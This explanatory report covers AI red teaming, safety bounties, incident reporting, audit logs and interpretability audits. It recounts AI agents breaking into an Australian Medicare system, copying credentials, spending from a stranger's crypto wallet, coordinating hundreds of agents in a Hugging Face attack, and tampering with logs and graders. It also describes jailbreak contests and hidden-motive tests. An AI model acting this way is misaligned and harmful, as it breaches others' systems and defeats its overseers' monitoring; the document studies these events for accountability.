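Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming has become too vague a term to base rules on. They examined six exercises, most by AI companies, and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what the term covers, who should do the testing or what to publish afterwards. In some exercises, specialists worked for six or seven months before a model's release. In others, members of the public had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to whatever was easiest to break. A third kind used language models to attack other language models.

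Later exercises have been just as varied. In spring 2025 AISI and the security company Gray Swan held a month-long public contest on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Participants attacked 22 models 1.8 million times, succeeded 62,000 times, and won $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). In 2026 Anthropic's researchers tested the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model.

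| Exercise | What the success rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own assistants, 2022 | Attacks that testers rated successful themselves | About 35% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Submissions that judges accepted, depending on the task | 20–76% |
| Gray Swan and AISI, 2025 | Successes among all attempts | About 3.4% |
| Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, 2026 | Simulated attacks that got past the safeguards | 64–100% |

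The 2025 figure includes every failed attempt, so a contestant who failed 28 times and then succeeded would have a success rate of about 3.4% and would still have broken the model. The figure therefore does not show that the agents of 2025 were ten times as safe as the assistants of 2022.

Feffer and colleagues also object to what researchers test for. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness is disputed, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms they thought everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data. They consider this a poor use of effort. Their division is debatable because they count bomb-building instructions as a disputed harm, reasoning that some people would accept them in certain contexts.

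Their best-known criticism is that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning it reassures people without making them much safer. None of the six exercises led a company to cancel a release, but this is only weak evidence for the criticism. A company might fix the flaws it finds and then reasonably release the model, and one that abandoned a model might never publish an account of the tests. Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos Preview to the public in 2026 also shows that what a company learns about a model's dangers can affect its release.

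Feffer and colleagues object to treating red teaming as sufficient proof of safety, but they do not want companies to stop doing it. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and the researchers accept that companies may use it effectively in private.

### What a private exercise proves

A company can learn a lot from a red teaming exercise even when outsiders learn almost nothing from it. Suppose one developer reports three flaws after five people tested its model for two weeks, and another reports 300 after fifty people tested for six months. The second model may well be safer, because its developer knows about more of its flaws and can repair them. But a customer who saw only the two totals would probably choose the first model.

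The Technology Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* therefore advises against rewarding companies for reporting the fewest failures. It suggests asking how a company tested, which risks it considered and how it used the results. This is good advice, but companies often withhold the answers. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, only three led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour, and none to a full published account of the cost. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that most organisations have strong reasons not to share findings, which can be offensive, embarrassing or useful to attackers. When a company does publish results, readers need to know how it counted them, including whether it counted refusals as successes, as OpenAI did in its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

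The two purposes of red teaming also conflict. Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Wood and Duggan, who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit", because people may share less about weaknesses if they think they are being judged. The 2018 report's use of red teaming depends on staff being frank with one another. For the 2020 report's purpose, outsiders need to see some of the results, which gives a company a reason to prefer a less rigorous exercise.

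Companies could reduce this conflict by keeping most findings private but letting an independent auditor check that the exercise was serious and that the repairs worked. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggests that audits could assess the quality of red teaming. Feffer and colleagues propose that companies at least disclose the important risks they chose not to test. Such disclosure would help attackers less than a list of successful attacks would, and it would let a hospital, for instance, see that the company had not tested a model's medical advice.

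Outside testers can help. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of people from AI companies, academia and civil society in which 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI companies should hire outside red teams before releasing powerful models. But outsiders usually cannot stop a release, and employees may hesitate to recommend stopping one. Research by Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which the MacArthur Foundation summarises in *Red-Teaming for Public Interest AI*, found that red teaming can be more effective while a system is still in development. Outsiders who first see a model only weeks before its release cannot influence most of its design.

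### Shared methods and their risks

The industry has built parts of the community that the 2020 report proposed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, published a short guide to red teaming in 2023, and the DEF CON events bring together testers from many backgrounds. These efforts resemble the report's recommendation, but the report may not have inspired them.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warns in a footnote that such cooperation could give testers a "false sense of security" if those at different companies all adopt the same inadequate approach. Suppose a team's methods find 70% of a model's serious flaws. A second team with independent methods of the same quality would find 70% of the rest, so together they would miss 9%. If the second team used the first team's methods and found the same flaws, the two teams would still miss 30%, but the company could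 say that both had examined the model.

Standards therefore need to make results comparable without making every team search in the same places. Feffer and colleagues try to do this with a list of questions for organisers about their threat model, the testers' skills and resources, their criteria for success and who is responsible for repairs. The list does not prescribe a method. *To Err is AI* recommends practices for reporting flaws and staffing safety teams. With Inspect, the program from the 2024 event, people can choose different tests and run them in the same software.

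The choice of testers can matter as much as the method. In a public exercise in Singapore, testers needed just over an hour to get past a safeguard in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, according to *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026) by the Singaporean regulator IMDA. IMDA thinks the model may have understood Khmer less well because it was trained on less Khmer text. This is a single example, not an average, but a team that tested only in English would have missed the problem.

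## Paying for reported flaws and sharing AI incidents

A company chooses who joins its red team, and the team finds only the problems its members think to look for. The third and fourth recommendations of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* are meant to draw on what people outside the team know. The third is for developers to offer bounties to outsiders who report problems, and the fourth is for developers to share incidents with outsiders when something has gone wrong. Both depend on people choosing to report problems, and in 2020 many had good reasons not to.

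### From bug bounties to bias and safety bounties

Someone who discovers a flaw in a program can tell its maker, publish it, or sell it to a criminal. A *bug bounty* encourages them to tell the maker by offering a legal way to report the flaw and a payment that rises with its severity. By 2020, software companies had paid many millions of dollars in bounties.

The 2020 report proposed extending the idea to bias and safety. Journalists, campaigners and academics were already finding such problems without any reward from the companies. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, for instance, had discovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected millions of patients. Ordinary users often had nowhere to complain except social media. The authors thought more of these people would go to the developer first if it listened and paid, though they accepted that going public is sometimes right. A bounty can also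 test a developer's claims. A company's claim that its system stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions becomes more believable if skilled people try and fail to earn a large reward for disproving it. But the authors warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to give much assurance.

J. B. Rubinovitz, a co-author of the 2020 report, explored bias bounties in 2018, and the report cites that work for its list of problems an organiser has to solve. One is deciding how much to pay for each flaw. It is much harder to rank a photo tool that overlooks dark-skinned faces against a chatbot that gives one user in a million dangerous advice than to see that a flaw exposing every customer's password is worse than one that crashes a single page. The organiser also has to decide who judges the entries, and judges may disagree about whether an answer is harmful at all.

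Disclosure and repair are also harder for AI. Security researchers customarily give a software maker time to respond before they publish a flaw, but in 2020 AI had no equivalent custom. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, whereas a bias may come from millions of training examples. The 2020 report argued that a developer should sometimes pay for a report of a flaw it can't fix, because it can at least warn users. The report also called for clear rules for handling private reports, since a company that collects reports and ignores them gives outsiders little assurance.

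A badly designed bounty can reward the wrong work. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* raised the concern that bounties could draw talented people into poorly specified problems. Paying per report also favours quantity, as Anthropic found in 2022 when some of its paid testers reused a template to earn money faster.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Twitter tried the idea a year after the report. In 2020, users had complained that its photo-cropping tool cut out Black people. The tool relied on a saliency algorithm, which predicts what a person would want to see first in a picture. Twitter's own analysis confirmed that the algorithm did not treat everyone fairly. In May 2021, the company began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones, according to its account in Machine Learning Times.

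Twitter then invited the public to look for other harms. It accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (Twitter, 2021). Contestants received the algorithm's code and competed for $7,000 in prizes (Tech Brew, 2021). Rumman Chowdhury, who led the contest with Jutta Williams, had commented on drafts of the 2020 report, but this doesn't show that the report inspired the contest.

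Bogdan Kulynych won first prize by generating artificial faces and altering them gradually. The algorithm gave more weight to faces he had made slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) lists other groups that contestants found the algorithm disadvantaged. 9to5Mac reports that Roya Pakzad, who came third, tested memes in two languages and found that the algorithm favoured Latin script over Arabic. Another contestant found that it favoured emoji with light skin.

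In one week and for very little money, outsiders found harms well beyond the one that had prompted the complaints. Someone who reads Arabic is more likely to think of testing Arabic, which is the main argument for inviting people the company would not have hired. But Twitter had chosen an easy case. The tool did only one thing, contestants could run it on their own computers, and the company was already phasing it out. A bounty on a product that earns most of a company's revenue would be a harder test of the company's willingness to listen.

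### Safety bounties since 2025

AI companies' bounties have since focused on *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past a filter meant to stop its model Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Contestants had to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four people succeeded, one with a single method that worked on all eight, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. That summer OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It admitted only vetted applicants, who had to keep their findings confidential.

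| Bounty or contest | Prize money | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | $7,000 in total | Any harm that the judges found convincing |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $55,000 paid | Answers to eight forbidden questions |
| Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute, spring 2025 | $171,800 in total | Getting an AI agent to break its rules |
| OpenAI, summer 2025 | $25,000 for the first success | One prompt that obtained answers to ten forbidden questions |

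The safety contests avoided much of the difficulty of pricing and judging by testing something narrower. A contestant either gets all eight answers or doesn't, so the judges don't have to weigh one kind of harm against another. The result is also closer to a verifiable claim, namely that no single method defeats the filter. Anthropic's contest disproved that claim within days. Twitter's contestants could report harms that nobody at Twitter had thought of, whereas a jailbreak contest is unlikely to reveal that its organisers chose the wrong eight questions. OpenAI's secrecy was reasonable, since a working prompt might help someone build a weapon, but it limited what the public could learn.

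Companies' permanent programmes also cover safety and security more than bias. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It classifies Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, OpenAI's on the similar platform Bugcrowd, and Google's AI programme as covering vulnerabilities, a term that comes mainly from software security. Google recognises four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its programme, and it sends complaints about a model's content to other channels. Someone who found that a chatbot gave worse career advice to women would probably have to use one of those channels.

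### Legal protection for people who test AI

Unlike Twitter's contestants, people who test a commercial chatbot on their own initiative usually don't have the company's permission, and the terms of service may forbid the tests they need to run. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage honest safety research. Stanford HAI gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could threaten American national security. The companies' policies forbid jailbreaking the models to find out, so the researcher risks losing access or even facing legal action.

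Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Its legal part would protect testers from lawsuits, and its technical part would protect their accounts from suspension. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one. They pointed out that people who look for security flaws in ordinary software already had voluntary promises from companies, safeguards from the US Department of Justice and established customs for disclosure.

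A tester who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent may type the same words as a poisoner. If a company took no action against anyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would have an easy excuse. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues address this problem mainly through conditions on what testers do with their findings. To keep the protection, testers would have to disclose flaws responsibly, leave sensitive information alone and obey other laws. A person who sold a jailbreak would lose it. This works better for lawsuits, which come later, than for account suspensions, because an automatic system may block a tester long before anyone can judge their intentions.

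Companies can act without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they publish explicit permission to test, name a channel for reports on many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws. Such promises would help most researchers, but they would be less reassuring to someone with a very damaging finding, because the company would also decide whether the tester had met its conditions.

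### One flaw, many developers

A trick that works on one company's chatbot often works on others, so one discovery may require several reports. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to for their 2026 study did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or did not know which to use. Some developers had two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Of the 12 reporting systems in the study, only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

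The systems also required very different amounts of information. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, while one run by MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. People who report flaws want a short form, but developers need details. Claude, for instance, exists in several versions and runs inside other companies' products, so an engineer who doesn't know which version failed may be unable to reproduce the problem.

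Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this work. A person first classifies the problem, and the form then shows only the questions that apply. It requires six answers and produces a standard report that a computer can read. The person can keep the report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Child safety experts warned them that someone reporting illegal images of children might break the law by attaching the evidence, and FLARE-AI gives guidance on this. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave such guidance.

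*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes something similar on a larger scale. Disclosure centres would label each report, and organisations would subscribe to the labels that concern them. Meta might receive every report about a particular version of its Llama model, while a government agency might ask for those about computer security. Either scheme would get a report to more of the right people, but neither can make those people act on it. The Belfer Center found that most significant safety problems received no specific public response, even though outsiders had already published reports of them.

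### Why developers keep incidents to themselves

Bounties deal with problems that outsiders find. Developers are often the first to learn of other problems, because only they can see what happened during training or inside a customer's system. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines an *AI incident* as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. This includes near misses, which other developers can learn from before anyone gets hurt.

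A company that publishes an AI incident bears all the bad publicity, while other developers learn how to avoid the same mistake. Suppose ten developers each have one incident to report, and publishing it harms the developer by 5 units and benefits each of the other nine by 1. If all ten publish, each loses 5 and gains 9, ending up 4 better off. But a developer that stays silent while the rest publish gains 9 and loses nothing, so without some agreement each has a reason to stay silent.

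The 2020 report proposed making it easier for companies to share incidents. A company would describe an incident in confidence to a neutral third party, which would sign a non-disclosure agreement and remove anything that identified the company. An organisation would run a database with strong encryption for private incidents, and dedicated researchers would look for patterns in it. Someone would also have to publicise the database so that developers contributed to it and used it.

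This would lower the cost in the example from 5, but a developer facing a cost of even 1 would still do better by staying silent. Sharing the private reports only with developers that contribute their own would give developers a reason to take part. Anonymity also makes the reports less useful for verifying developers' claims, because customers can't tell from an anonymous case study which company to avoid, though the industry can still learn about the danger. The details could still identify the company, because so few companies build the most advanced models. The authors acknowledged that a record of shared incidents can show a company admits to some of its problems, but proving it has admitted to all of them would take other mechanisms.

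### Cooperation and antitrust law

Competitors that meet to share information also have to consider antitrust law, which prohibits unreasonable restraints on trade. In an appendix, the 2020 report explains how American courts distinguish lawful cooperation from unlawful collusion. They automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, limit output, rig bids or divide a market. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, under which a court looks at the particular industry and weighs the agreement's effects on competition.

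A safety motive does not excuse an agreement that harms competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would make their work unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had already chosen to protect competition, so the engineers could not defend themselves by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. The report notes that courts have consistently rejected such defences.

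This leaves companies considerable room to share incidents. American authorities accept that competitors can help consumers by exchanging useful know-how or developing products together, but weigh these benefits against harms such as higher prices, more uniform products and slower progress. By that reasoning, a meeting where engineers describe how an agent escaped its restrictions should be fairly safe legally. An agreement to delay their next models until everyone had a solution would be much harder to defend, even if the delay were sensible. A neutral third party could help by removing prices, release dates and product plans from reports before rivals saw them. The appendix also warns that companies might use verification to disguise arrangements that hurt consumers.

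### The AI Incident Database

Partnership on AI had started building part of this infrastructure before the 2020 report came out. Volunteers and contractors collected publicly known cases in which AI had caused harm and entered them by hand in the AI Incident Database. Jingying Yang, who helped host the San Francisco workshop, had argued for a more robust way to share incidents, and Partnership on AI said it was working on this with its partners. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database.

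In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health website, which the AI Incident Database lists as incident 1707. If the database numbers incidents in sequence, it has grown to roughly 1,700 incidents in about six years. Each record can include several reports of the same event, and this one had five.

The collection is useful for finding examples but poor at showing how often things go wrong. Because it depends heavily on public information, the total rises when journalists pay more attention to AI as well as when AI does more harm. It also counts very different events together. Another entry is about a $439,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, in which academics found references to works that apparently did not exist. That case is mainly relevant to people who use AI without checking its output, while the health website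 case is relevant to people who train agents, so a total that includes both is of little use to either group.

The database also lacks two of the ideas from 2020. It publishes its entries, so it does not suit a company that wants to share an incident only in confidence. According to Longpre and colleagues' comparison, it does not coordinate with the other organisations that a report affects. The greatest gap is the incidents that developers never mention. For three months after the Australian incident, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have added it to the database.

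### What the law requires developers to report

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* said that experience with voluntary incident sharing could inform a legal duty to report incidents, but it did not propose one. Lawmakers in Europe and two American states have since created such duties.

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
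| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | The Act says "without undue delay"; the code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |

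The deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so they do little to speed up reporting of incidents it is slow to notice. The definition of an incident matters even more. California's covers severe events, such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most near misses fall below these thresholds, so developers still largely decide whether to disclose them.

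### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a good test of how well voluntary sharing works. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI began searching its records for similar events. On 16 September, it published six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it would investigate and disclose cases in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. A month later there were 19 reports, as Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of the incidents happened in May or June.

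Some of the reports are unflattering and detailed enough for other developers to learn from. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had tried to block it. Its written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical, but it continued. A second model, which graded the first one's answers, did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. Grades influence what a model does next time, and Yoshua Bengio argued in September that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful cheating when the grader failed to detect it. In another case, on 26 June, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it without permission. OpenAI discovered this in September.

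The incident in Australia shows the weaknesses of the voluntary approach. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the model could not easily find the figures, it got into the non-public part of Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It ran commands, copied internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's models had also gathered data from three other Australian bodies, though their attempts to get past access controls at one of them failed.

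Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reconstructs the delay from news reports and OpenAI's account. The later dates in the table come from OpenAI and news reports.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the Medicare statistics service |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds this while reviewing old records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia |
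| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises publicly |
| 6 October | Lawmakers question OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon |
| 10 November | The government announces its response |

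OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach. It needed about 58 days to notice the breach and about 26 more to report it. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for both the breach and its response. Services Australia was also slow. After reading the email, it took four days to alert the government's security specialists and 11 days to contact OpenAI.

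OpenAI also had no settled rule about which events to disclose. SiliconANGLE reports that the company treated one incident as a security breach and announced it the next day, but regarded a model's activity on a wiki as another example of misbehaviour already described in its research. The company said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases. Without one, two honest employees could disagree about whether to report the same event to a government or describe it in a paper.

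What followed partly fits the 2020 report's argument that disclosing an incident hurts the company that does it. OpenAI had to answer to lawmakers at a hearing, where it conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Rivals may conclude that saying nothing is safer. But much of the criticism was about the delay, so a company could also conclude that it should report sooner. The 19 cases do not show that OpenAI's models misbehave more than those of a company that has published none, and nobody outside OpenAI can check that the list is complete.

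Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese plans a regulator that would enforce standards for all frontier AI companies operating in the country, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The standards would require companies to notify the government quickly of incidents, including misaligned behaviour, and would carry financial penalties that the government has not yet specified. The notification requirement would cover near misses that California's law leaves out.

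The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, but the one on reporting asks it only to "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The plan is therefore less settled than headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggest. The government has also kept the review's findings secret. Even a strict duty to report within a day of discovery would have saved only about 25 of the 84 days. Saving the rest would have required OpenAI to watch its models more closely during training, which it says it now does. It has also blocked them from the live internet during training and evaluation.

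## Audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning

OpenAI discovered its agent's break-in at the Australian health website about two months later, by reviewing old records. The fifth recommendation of the 2020 report is meant to ensure that such records exist. The sixth and seventh cover the other two software mechanisms, interpretability and the protection of private data.

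### What an audit trail records

In 2020, AI systems generally lacked audit trails covering both design and operation, which made it hard to hold anyone accountable for what the systems did.

Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist at dusk. The car's operating log might show that its software mistook the cyclist for a shadow, but the log alone would not show who could have prevented the mistake. Training records might show that the software had learned from very few pictures taken at dusk, and test records might show whether anyone had tried it in poor light. Documents from the start of the project might show that nobody had listed dusk among the conditions the car had to handle.

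Other industries offered two precedents for AI audit trails. Commercial aircraft carry flight data recorders, which capture many kinds of data every second. IEC 61508, a basic safety standard that nuclear power and many other industries require, also covers how engineers develop a system. To meet such standards, a company typically has to document an unbroken chain from each safety requirement to the software design and then to the tests. This is harder for machine learning because no engineer writes the part of a program that recognises cyclists, for example, so the chain has to run through the training data instead.

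In 2020, AI developers could already log code changes, training runs and every output of a model. They had no agreed standard for which records to keep, and any choice involves trade-offs between completeness, cost and protection against tampering. The 2020 report recommended that standards bodies set such a standard and publish it free of charge, although standards are often not free.

### The EU's logging duty

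The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically while they operate, much as a flight recorder does. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, or if it is part of certain products that the EU already regulates for safety.

In early December 2026 this duty did not yet bind anyone. The rules apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The listed uses were originally due to come under the rules in August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers postponed both dates in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that received final approval in June.

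One reason for the delay was that the standards weren't ready. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but without one it has to work out for itself what an adequate log contains.

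The 2020 report relied on standards bodies to do this work, and the European experience suggests that they may be too slow for AI. Postponing the rules also doesn't settle whether they are sensible. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly gave more time.

### How outsiders used OpenAI's logs

Logs have already helped outsiders investigate an AI incident, even though no legal duty applied. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the models had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

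Their investigation greatly changed the public account of the attack. About 700 agents had taken part over six days, not one or two as previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, illustrates the findings with the agents' transcripts and messages. Testing the finished models could not have established how many agents took part in July.

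The investigators still depended on OpenAI for the records. They state that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust both the investigators' judgement and the completeness of the records OpenAI had kept.

Greenblatt writes that the agents also tried to tamper with logs while trying to trick the program that scored their work. A developer therefore needs to keep a log where the logged system cannot change it. The developer can also add to each entry a short code computed from the entry before it, so that altering an old entry makes every later code wrong. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the codes to hide a change, unless the developer regularly deposits the latest code with an outsider. Even then, the codes would show only that nobody had changed the log since the deposit, not that it was complete or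 accurate in the first place.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, in addition to reading transcripts. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These steps could help because a log can record what an agent did and wrote but may not show why.

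### Two tests of an explanation

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposes two tests for interpretability methods. An explanation should help its user understand how the model makes predictions, and it should be *faithful*, meaning it accurately reflects what the model does.

An explanation can be easy to understand but wrong about how the model reached its decision. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that her income was too low, when the model actually rejected her because of her postcode. She could double her income and be rejected again. A printout of all the model's parameters would be faithful to the model but no use to her. The right explanation also depends on the user, since a regulator may want to know how the model treats everyone, while the applicant wants to know about her own case.

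In 2020, researchers mostly surveyed people to test whether explanations were helpful. Testing whether they were faithful to the model was harder because nobody knew the correct answer. Anyone who could already predict a model's behaviour in all circumstances would not need an explanation of it. The 2020 report warned that, without enough rigour, interpretability could lead people to trust a system because of a clear but misleading explanation. The authors did not think every system had to be interpretable, and accepted that a long record of good performance might sometimes be enough.

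### Reading a hidden motive

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which interpretability helped auditors examine a language model. A model produces *activations* as it works, which are long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description scored higher when the reconstruction was closer to the original. This partly tests whether the description is faithful, without anyone needing to know the correct description in advance.

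Anthropic then tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive drove dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. To succeed, an auditor had to identify the single motive behind them all without seeing the data used to implant it. Auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

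This is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. If each attempt had a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts would include at least one correct answer about 72% of the time, but an auditor investigating a real model wouldn't know which of the ten to believe. Anthropic treats the result cautiously because a planted motive may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

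The company also used the tool on tests of its commercial models. The descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, compared with less than 1% of the ordinary conversations that Anthropic examined. If that is right, auditors who see only a model's answers may be seeing better behaviour than it shows in ordinary use.

The descriptions can be wrong, however. One stated that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's staff therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also point out a weakness in the scoring. A description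 can help reconstruct an activation merely by repeating the text the model was reading, which tells an auditor nothing new. They found that long training sometimes made the descriptions less useful for auditing even as the reconstructions improved.

### When looking inside doesn't help

Other experiments were less encouraging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI investigator could use different tools to identify hidden behaviours in 56 models built for the study. Each model had one of 14 such behaviours and would seldom admit to it. One model's hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, in 8 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, and in 14 with a model trained to answer questions about activations.

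But two tools that didn't examine the model's internals did better still, with 15 successes each. Across all the models, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting alone and 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the tools that examined activations made the investigator slightly worse on average, partly because it followed false leads they produced.

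These results complicate the argument for giving auditors white-box access, since access to a model's internals helps only if the auditor can interpret them well. The results don't refute the argument, because the hidden behaviours were artificial and interpretability tools may improve. Some of the successful prompting methods also need more control over a model than an ordinary chat window offers.

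Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short program that picks random numbers, evidently because of the names of the program's two inputs. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The researchers gave an AI system many such cases and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the target model's behaviour. Three interpretability tools, including Anthropic's, did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. Their output sometimes helped and sometimes misled it. The output of Anthropic's tool explicitly included the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

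The 2020 warning therefore still applies. Interpretability can give an auditor a lead, but a convincing description of a model's thoughts isn't yet good evidence of why it acted. Interpretability evidence is also mostly available to insiders. Anthropic employees or research fellows worked on all four of these studies. They released tools that others can use on open models, but outsiders can't apply them to Claude without its activations.

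### Three ways to protect data

*Privacy-preserving machine learning* could help auditors get access to a model's internals by letting companies grant it without giving away secrets. The 2020 report also discussed the privacy of people whose data AI systems learn from. An employee or a hacker might read the raw data, someone might extract it from the trained model, or a thief might take the model itself. The methods below deal with different parts of this problem.

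| Method | How it works | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Phones or organisations train a shared model on their own data and send back only changes to the model | Raw data, from whoever runs the central server | Anything the model memorises; the model itself |
| Differential privacy | A measured amount of random noise hides each person's contribution | Individual records, from people who see the results or use the model | Patterns in the whole group; the model itself |
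| Encrypted computation | Computers process data without decrypting it | Data and model during the computation | Whatever the result reveals |

A developer might combine privacy methods when training a phone keyboard to predict the next word. With federated learning, the messages stay on each phone, but the shared model might still memorise someone's address and suggest it to a stranger. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's messages can affect the model, which makes this much less likely. Neither method stops someone from stealing the finished model.

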